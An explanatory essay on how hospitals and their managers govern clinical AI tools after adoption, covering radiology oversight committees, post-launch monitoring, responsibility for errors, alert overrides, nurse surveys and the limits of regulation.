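After adopting a tool, a hospital still has to decide who answers its alerts, when staff may ignore it, who checks that it keeps working and who can switch it off. For *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people in the United States and Britain about how radiology departments handle such questions. Practice varied widely across the interviewees' 15 institutions.

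The interviews took place between March 2024 and March 2025. Eight participants were radiologists, eight worked in medical physics or radiation oncology, and the rest were researchers, industry staff and a former regulator. Sixteen had helped govern AI for a hospital, a professional society or a regulator. All but one of the Americans worked at academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise, so ordinary hospitals probably have less AI governance than the participants described.

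The phrase "Wild West" in the title comes from an American physicist whose hospital was still writing its policy. Practice was no more uniform in Britain, although its health service is far more centralised. The government paid for stroke-detection tools across England in 2020 and later for other kinds of tool, but each hospital worked out for itself how to run them. One British radiologist worried that some hospitals did this in a "slightly dodgy" way because they lacked the staff and equipment to do it well.

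Part of the reason is that departments acquire the tools gradually. Radiologists are expected to train on a new kind of scanner, but an AI tool looks like one more addition to software they already have. One American radiologist described departments that realise they have five tools and are not really tracking the quality of any. No single purchase had been big enough to make anyone ask who was in charge of the tools.

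### Committees built by volunteers

Most of the committees in the study began with clinicians or physicists who thought their hospital needed one. Ganesh and colleagues call these people "governance entrepreneurs", because they invest their own time and reputation in the hope of a later benefit. Many did the work unpaid, and some hospitals relied on medical students and junior doctors who would soon move on. In Britain, some applied for short-term grants or charity money to keep going.

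Medical physicists, who already check that imaging equipment is safe, often pushed for more formal rules. Several complained that senior managers overlooked them when buying AI but then expected their advice on quality. Joining a committee gave them a say, so their enthusiasm for governance was also about their standing in the hospital.

No rule prescribes who should sit on such a committee or what it should cover. One American committee had physicians, imaging scientists, nurses, IT staff and an ethicist, while a British one included patients. Another American physicist wanted a broad membership but feared that such a large group would never get anything done. One committee copied its structure from a journal article. Radiologists tended to think about tools that detect disease, and physicists about tools that produce images. One committee had already widened its scope from radiology to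 all imaging and expected to cover all of medicine eventually.

Committees also differed in how much power they had. Some made a tool pass several tests before anyone could use it. A member of a less strict committee said it usually asked for better documentation instead of refusing, because people who heard "no" too often would find a way around it. This worry is reasonable, since a committee that staff bypass won't know which tools are running, though one that never refuses a tool can't protect patients from bad ones.

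### Checking a tool that is already running

Participants were least sure about who should monitor a tool after its launch. A British clinical scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring until people agreed whose job it was. Another participant said that getting approval took so much effort that later checks became an afterthought, and that departments were surprised when asked for monthly reports. A hospital would routinely audit and appraise a member of staff who did the same work as the tool. A radiologist at a smaller American hospital trusted vendors to report how their tools were performing.

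Radiologists elsewhere had made little more progress, as Chow, Lee and Wu found in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025). Of the 16 American and European radiologists they interviewed between April and June 2024, ten were not monitoring any tool, mostly because their projects were still being tested. The usual method was to compare the tool's results on old scans with the radiologists' reports. That works for a trial in which radiologists can't see the tool's output, but once they can, some of the agreement will come from the tool's influence on their reports.

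Several departments had devised their own ways to collect complaints. In some, radiologists could save a puzzling case to a shared folder or scan a QR code to fill in a form. A local AI lead then reviewed the cases, told colleagues which kinds of cases the tool tended to get wrong, and reported the errors to the vendor. Giving the vendor reports it can act on is much of what a middle manager can do to improve a tool she didn't build.

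The collected cases are a poor measure of accuracy, however. One radiologist pointed out that only some people press an "agree or disagree" button, and that they press it more often for errors than for correct results. Suppose a tool raises 100 flags, 60 of them right, and radiologists respond to half of the wrong flags but only a tenth of the right ones. The manager receives 20 complaints and six confirmations, so the tool seems to be right 23% of the time, although its PPV is 60%. A second department with the same tool, but whose radiologists reported fewer of its errors, would get a quite different figure.

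Reviewing a random sample of results, whether or not anyone had complained, would solve this problem, but a small sample can be imprecise. If a department checks 50 flags a month and the true PPV is 60%, chance alone could produce a monthly figure anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so a fall to 50% could easily go unnoticed for months. The complaints are still useful because a cluster of similar errors after a software update may appear in the folder well before the percentages change noticeably.

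One radiologist had learned to give colleagues regular feedback on what their reports had achieved, because otherwise they went back to their old routine. Others said they did the monitoring unpaid. One had received no advice on monitoring from the vendor. This radiologist wanted someone to define an "AI adverse event" so that doctors could report a harmful error the way they report a drug's side effects.

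Monitoring for bias was even harder. Image files often lack reliable information about a patient's ethnicity, so a department might not be able to sort its patients into groups for a subgroup audit.

Some large hospitals can do much more. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic team that has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. But even this team has only recently paid more attention to monitoring, and it found few published accounts of how to do it.

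Chow had worked as a radiologist, was employed by a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the 16 participants. This may have made participants franker about technical problems or more polite about vendors. It is unlikely to explain their complaints about unpaid work, which Ganesh and colleagues also heard.

### Who answers for a mistake

Most of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed held the clinician responsible for the outcome, usually whoever had signed the report or acted on it. Some gave legal reasons, and others cited doctors' duty to their patients or vendors' refusal to accept responsibility. One clinical scientist thought nobody should be blamed if everyone had acted in good faith.

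Holding the clinician responsible is simple but can be unfair. Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's sepsis tool, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A radiologist who did not choose the tool, can't inspect it and has never seen its local error rate is in roughly this position.

It can also become unclear who is responsible for a reading when people outside radiology see the tool's output. A British radiologist had heard of a case in which a tool flagged a brain haemorrhage and the radiologist who reviewed the scan found none. The treating physician had also seen the flag and insisted that the radiologist phone a neuroradiologist at another hospital in the middle of the night. The physician wanted that opinion only because both of them had seen the flag and they had no rule for deciding whose reading stood.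 A department can decide in advance whether anyone but the radiologist sees a raw flag, and what a physician who disagrees with the radiologist should do.

Managers elsewhere in Europe were also uncertain. For *Challenges to implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), Petersson, Larsson and colleagues interviewed 26 Swedish healthcare leaders between October 2020 and May 2021. The leaders thought the law had not kept up with AI and left unclear who was accountable for an algorithm's advice. They looked for gaps in existing law that would let them proceed, and lobbied politicians to change the rest. Only two of them worked in hospitals, and most talked about AI in general rather than a tool on their own ward.

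*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, based on interviews with 55 people in four European countries, also found an unclear division of tasks and tension between IT specialists and clinicians. It adds that one hospital's arrangement may not transfer to another because hospitals are organised so differently.

### What middle managers do once a tool is running

There is very little direct evidence on how managers govern these tools. *Transformative promise and implementation challenges* (Hirsikorpi, Hammarén and colleagues, 2026), the best review of healthcare managers' experience of AI, covers 16 studies with 1,099 participants. It includes AI used for management, such as staffing and forecasting, but deliberately excludes AI used in patient care and diagnosis, and so the tools discussed here. Only 8% of participants were classed as intermediate managers, though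 64% were nursing managers, many of whom presumably run wards.

The closest study is *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* (2026), by Dong, Xia and colleagues. Between August and October 2025, they interviewed 11 nurse managers who ran intensive care units in large hospitals across China. The managers described many technologies, including early-warning systems, delivery robots and training simulators, so only some of what they said concerns decision-support tools.

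One manager gave a rare first-hand account of changing an alert. Alerts rang on the handheld devices nurses were using to verify information, which caused delays and could have caused errors. The manager had the alerts sent to the nurses' watches instead. The manager could make this change because of having seen how the nurses worked, and no executive or vendor had to approve a new model. But moving an alert doesn't change its PPV, and a false alarm on the wrist may interrupt a nurse just as much. Dong and colleagues don't report whether the watches helped.

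Another manager's unit had enough staff to keep nurses at the bedside, and she noticed that they often saw a patient getting worse before the AI flagged it. The same tool might be useful on a unit with fewer nurses or at night. A manager can observe whether the tool lags behind the nurses, which a published accuracy figure would not show.

A third accepted false alarms as a normal part of the early period and expected them to become rarer as the system gathered data. That assumption is risky because most tools don't improve just by processing more patients. The developer has to retrain them and release a new version. Before telling her staff to be patient, a manager should ask the vendor whether and when it will release a retrained version.

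Complaints were also difficult to pass on. One manager said that IT staff who knew nothing about nursing produced software full of bugs, which needed constant repair. He wanted people who understood both fields, but there were few. Another said that some nurses preferred to discuss problems among themselves rather than take them to the head nurse. A manager who hears no complaints may therefore conclude that a tool is working well when her staff have already given up on it.

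Several of the managers wanted to promote AI more strongly, by giving bonuses to nurses who adopted it or requiring its use in certain situations. Dong and colleagues advise caution about making immature tools compulsory. The managers also named more things that helped than hindered. The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect the managers' position, since their job includes making the hospital's projects succeed.

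*Perspectives and Experiences of Nurse Managers on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes similar sensegiving, in which nurse managers act as role models and explain the technology's benefits so that nurses will adopt it. Little in either study suggests that managers saw it as their job to explain how often a tool would be wrong.

Managers in Swedish primary care had more experience with one tool already in use. It questions patients in an online chat, then gives staff a summary with a list of possible diagnoses and an urgency rating. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Siira, Tyskbo and Nygren interviewed 13 people who ran or coordinated the tool's use for *Healthcare leaders’ experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage* (2024). Some older nurses disliked having to learn yet another system and feared losing the chance to ask patients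 the first questions themselves.

The leaders tried to ease these fears and worked with the developer to refine the tool. They made progress with staff and the organisation of work, but technical problems remained. This is unsurprising, since a manager can talk to her nurses every day but has to wait for a vendor to fix the software. The tool's supplier named the first five participants, who suggested the rest, so the study may have missed people who had given up on the tool.

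A ward manager also has to consider the total number of alerts her staff receive. In *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, a German quality management representative complained that hospital software of all kinds produced more alerts than anyone could follow up. The interviews date from the summer of 2023, and only two of the 15 were with quality staff. Even so, a committee that reviews one tool at a time can miss this problem, because each of five tools might produce a tolerable number of false alarms, but the same nurse may have to answer all of them.

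*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals give nurse managers a formal role in configuring such systems, including the right to decide some matters and to receive written replies to their concerns. This would have helped the Chinese manager with the buggy software. The recommendation does not show how many hospitals do this.

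### Rules for overriding, and for switching off

Hospitals often ask clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert. Managers can use these reasons to find where a tool goes wrong, but giving them takes staff time. If a ward's staff correctly dismiss 88 false alerts a week and each explanation takes a minute, they spend almost an hour and a half a week justifying good decisions.

Such a rule may also change clinicians' decisions. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that clinicians may feel safer following the tool's advice than using their own judgement if only departing from it means extra paperwork. Apparent automation bias would then be a response to the hospital's own rule. The essay is an opinion piece, but a hospital could easily test the claim by dropping the requirement on some wards. It could also ask for a reason for one override in ten, chosen at random.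 This would take nine minutes a week on the ward above and still reveal common faults.

*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of bedside AI, recommends that hospitals track overrides and that nurses be able to override a wrong recommendation or report a suspected fault without fear for their jobs. These recommendations are compatible only if managers use the override figures to judge the tool and keep them out of nurses' appraisals.

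There is even less evidence on how managers decide to withdraw a tool. Michigan's committee paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained, while the Danish managers who saw their knee tool make an error said nothing and continued with the tool. Ganesh and colleagues describe a British case in which nobody had consulted staff before introducing a stroke-detection tool, and some staff turned it off. Managers can find it hard to tell a tool that has been turned off from one that is running and finding little. Patients' protection also then varies with who is on duty.

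### What nurses think of the managers

Nurses view this less favorably than the managers do. Black Book Research, a commercial research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026, and TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports the results.

| Statement | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|
| Managers treat AI output as objective although it lacks context | 56% |
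| I feel safe overriding AI | 38% |
| I use workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
| I spend more time explaining my decisions to managers or to quality, IT or compliance staff | 58% |
| AI dashboards replace direct discussion of the clinical context | 55% |
| AI-derived data are used in performance reviews or coaching | 51% |
| I am less willing to report a near miss | 33% |
| Executives do not understand the disruption at the bedside | 69% |

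If these figures are roughly right, some hospitals are damaging the information they need. Managers need honest overrides and near-miss reports to judge how well a tool is working, but nurses who expect the same data to appear in their appraisals have good reason not to provide them. Just over half of those polled had also changed the order of their care or the timing of their notes to avoid being flagged by a system, which makes the record less accurate.

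The poll is weak evidence, though. Even in a random sample of 202 nurses, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points by chance, and TechTarget does not say how the nurses were chosen. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. About a third did not use predictive alerts, and many used AI for staffing or documentation, so some were probably thinking of other software. Nobody checked the nurses' beliefs about their managers against what the managers did.

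Academic surveys are more careful but cover different questions. Clej and colleagues surveyed 239 Romanian nurses and linked alert fatigue to the intention to override. They also grouped the nurses by attitude. About 27% tended to trust AI too much, 41% had balanced trust and 32% resisted it. The resistant group felt least safe speaking up in their teams and had the strongest intention to override.

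This seems to conflict with the American poll, in which few nurses felt safe overriding. One explanation is that nurses who are afraid to question a tool openly may quietly dismiss its alerts or find a workaround. If so, a manager who makes overriding uncomfortable will see fewer recorded overrides, but nurses won't attend to the alerts any more closely. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so confirming this would require a study that compared nurses' answers with the alert records.

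### What the formal rules leave to the hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British counterpart focus on the product and the company that sells it. They set requirements for testing medical devices before sale but have little oversight of how hospitals then use them. Ganesh and colleagues note that some companies seek approval in a lower-risk category and assume that clinicians will use the tool beyond what the approval covers. One clinical scientist met a radiologist who had deployed several tools, believing that a CE mark meant they would work on the hospital's patients.

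| Rule or guidance | What it covers | What the hospital still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale (FDA, CE mark) | Whether a company may sell the device for a stated use | Whether it works on local patients, and who may use it for what |
| Monitoring duties on manufacturers (FDA, EU device law) | How the company follows its product after sale | What data to share with the company, and how to check the tool itself |
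| FDA guidance on planned changes | Updates a company may make under a plan the FDA has already authorised | Whether to test the tool again after each update |
| Joint statement by international radiology societies (2024) | Advises continuous monitoring, or a new evaluation at least once a year | Who does it, by what method and in whose working hours |
| Royal College of Radiologists' AI register | Where British departments use AI, if they choose to report it | Everything about accuracy, which the register does not record |

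Manufacturers have a duty to monitor how their tools perform, but they need patient data to do so, and a hospital's privacy rules may prevent it from sharing them. The manufacturer and the hospital can then each reasonably believe that the other is better placed to do the checking.

Plenty of guidance exists. Besides the joint statement, Chow and colleagues list a British standard, a framework from England's health technology assessor, an American College of Radiology programme for hospitals that use AI, and a draft guide from the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and other organisations. They found that such documents often stress that monitoring is important but don't explain how to do it in a working department. Participants in the "Wild West" study complained that too many bodies give overlapping advice, and one American radiologist compared these bodies to a dog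 marking its territory all over the neighbourhood.

American law does more about bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids healthcare providers that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A federal rule issued in 2024 applies this ban to decision-support tools. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

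A search for such inputs would have caught the Epic no-show model but missed the care-management score. The general ban on discrimination still applies to tools like that score, but a hospital that only reads lists of inputs won't know it has one. The rule also leaves the hospital to judge which efforts are reasonable, and a small hospital without analysts may decide that asking the vendor is enough.

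In practice, more than two in five US hospitals with predictive AI had not checked most of their models for bias in 2024, according to the national survey cited in the last section. Radiology may do no better at checking accuracy. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents were not comparing their AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'.

### Local judgement or common rules

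The best argument for leaving these decisions to each hospital is that a tool's errors depend on where it is used. The right threshold for one hospital's sepsis alerts would miss many cases at another, and an alert that helps a thinly staffed unit may only repeat what nurses elsewhere have already noticed. A national rule can't account for these differences. One British radiologist told Chow and colleagues that instructions from regional bodies did not always suit the hospitals under them. Local staff can also act quickly, as the manager did in moving the alerts to watches.

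The case for common rules is also strong, because local discretion helps most where hospitals have staff able to use it. A teaching hospital with physicists, data scientists and a committee can adapt a tool to its patients, while a small hospital may do nothing and leave its patients with a less safe version. Ganesh and colleagues warn that the present arrangement could entrench such inequalities.

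Some faults are also too rare for one hospital to find. A hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year from a minority group would need more than two years to collect the 2,200 required for the subgroup audit described earlier. Ten similar hospitals that used the same version of the tool and recorded the same data could do it in under three months. The American College of Radiology has started a register, Assess-AI, to collect performance data from across the country. It will be more useful if hospitals have to define an error the same way.

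In the United States, a federal programme continually reviews the equipment, staff and image quality of every mammography provider, and researchers cited by Chow and colleagues have suggested it as a model for AI. Under such a programme, an inspector could check that a hospital has named someone to monitor each tool, keeps a record of errors and retests the tool after an update, but couldn't easily tell from outside whether a ward's threshold is too low or whether a nurse was right to dismiss an alert.

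That suggests setting common rules for who is responsible and what gets recorded, while deciding locally on thresholds, who receives alerts and when to override them. Many participants in the "Wild West" study wanted something like this, asking for both standard guidance and strong local governance. The two can still conflict. If a national body judges hospitals by how many alerts their staff follow, a ward manager has much less freedom to tell nurses that an alert is only a reason to check on the patient.

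Cost may matter more than either argument. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* compared how professional groups saw the obstacles to AI and found that managers differed clearly from the others only on the cost of introducing it. Hospitals usually buy a tool to save staff time, so hours spent checking it look like lost savings. A rule that requires monitoring without funding it would probably produce monthly reports that nobody has time to read, while volunteers kept doing the useful checks in their own time.
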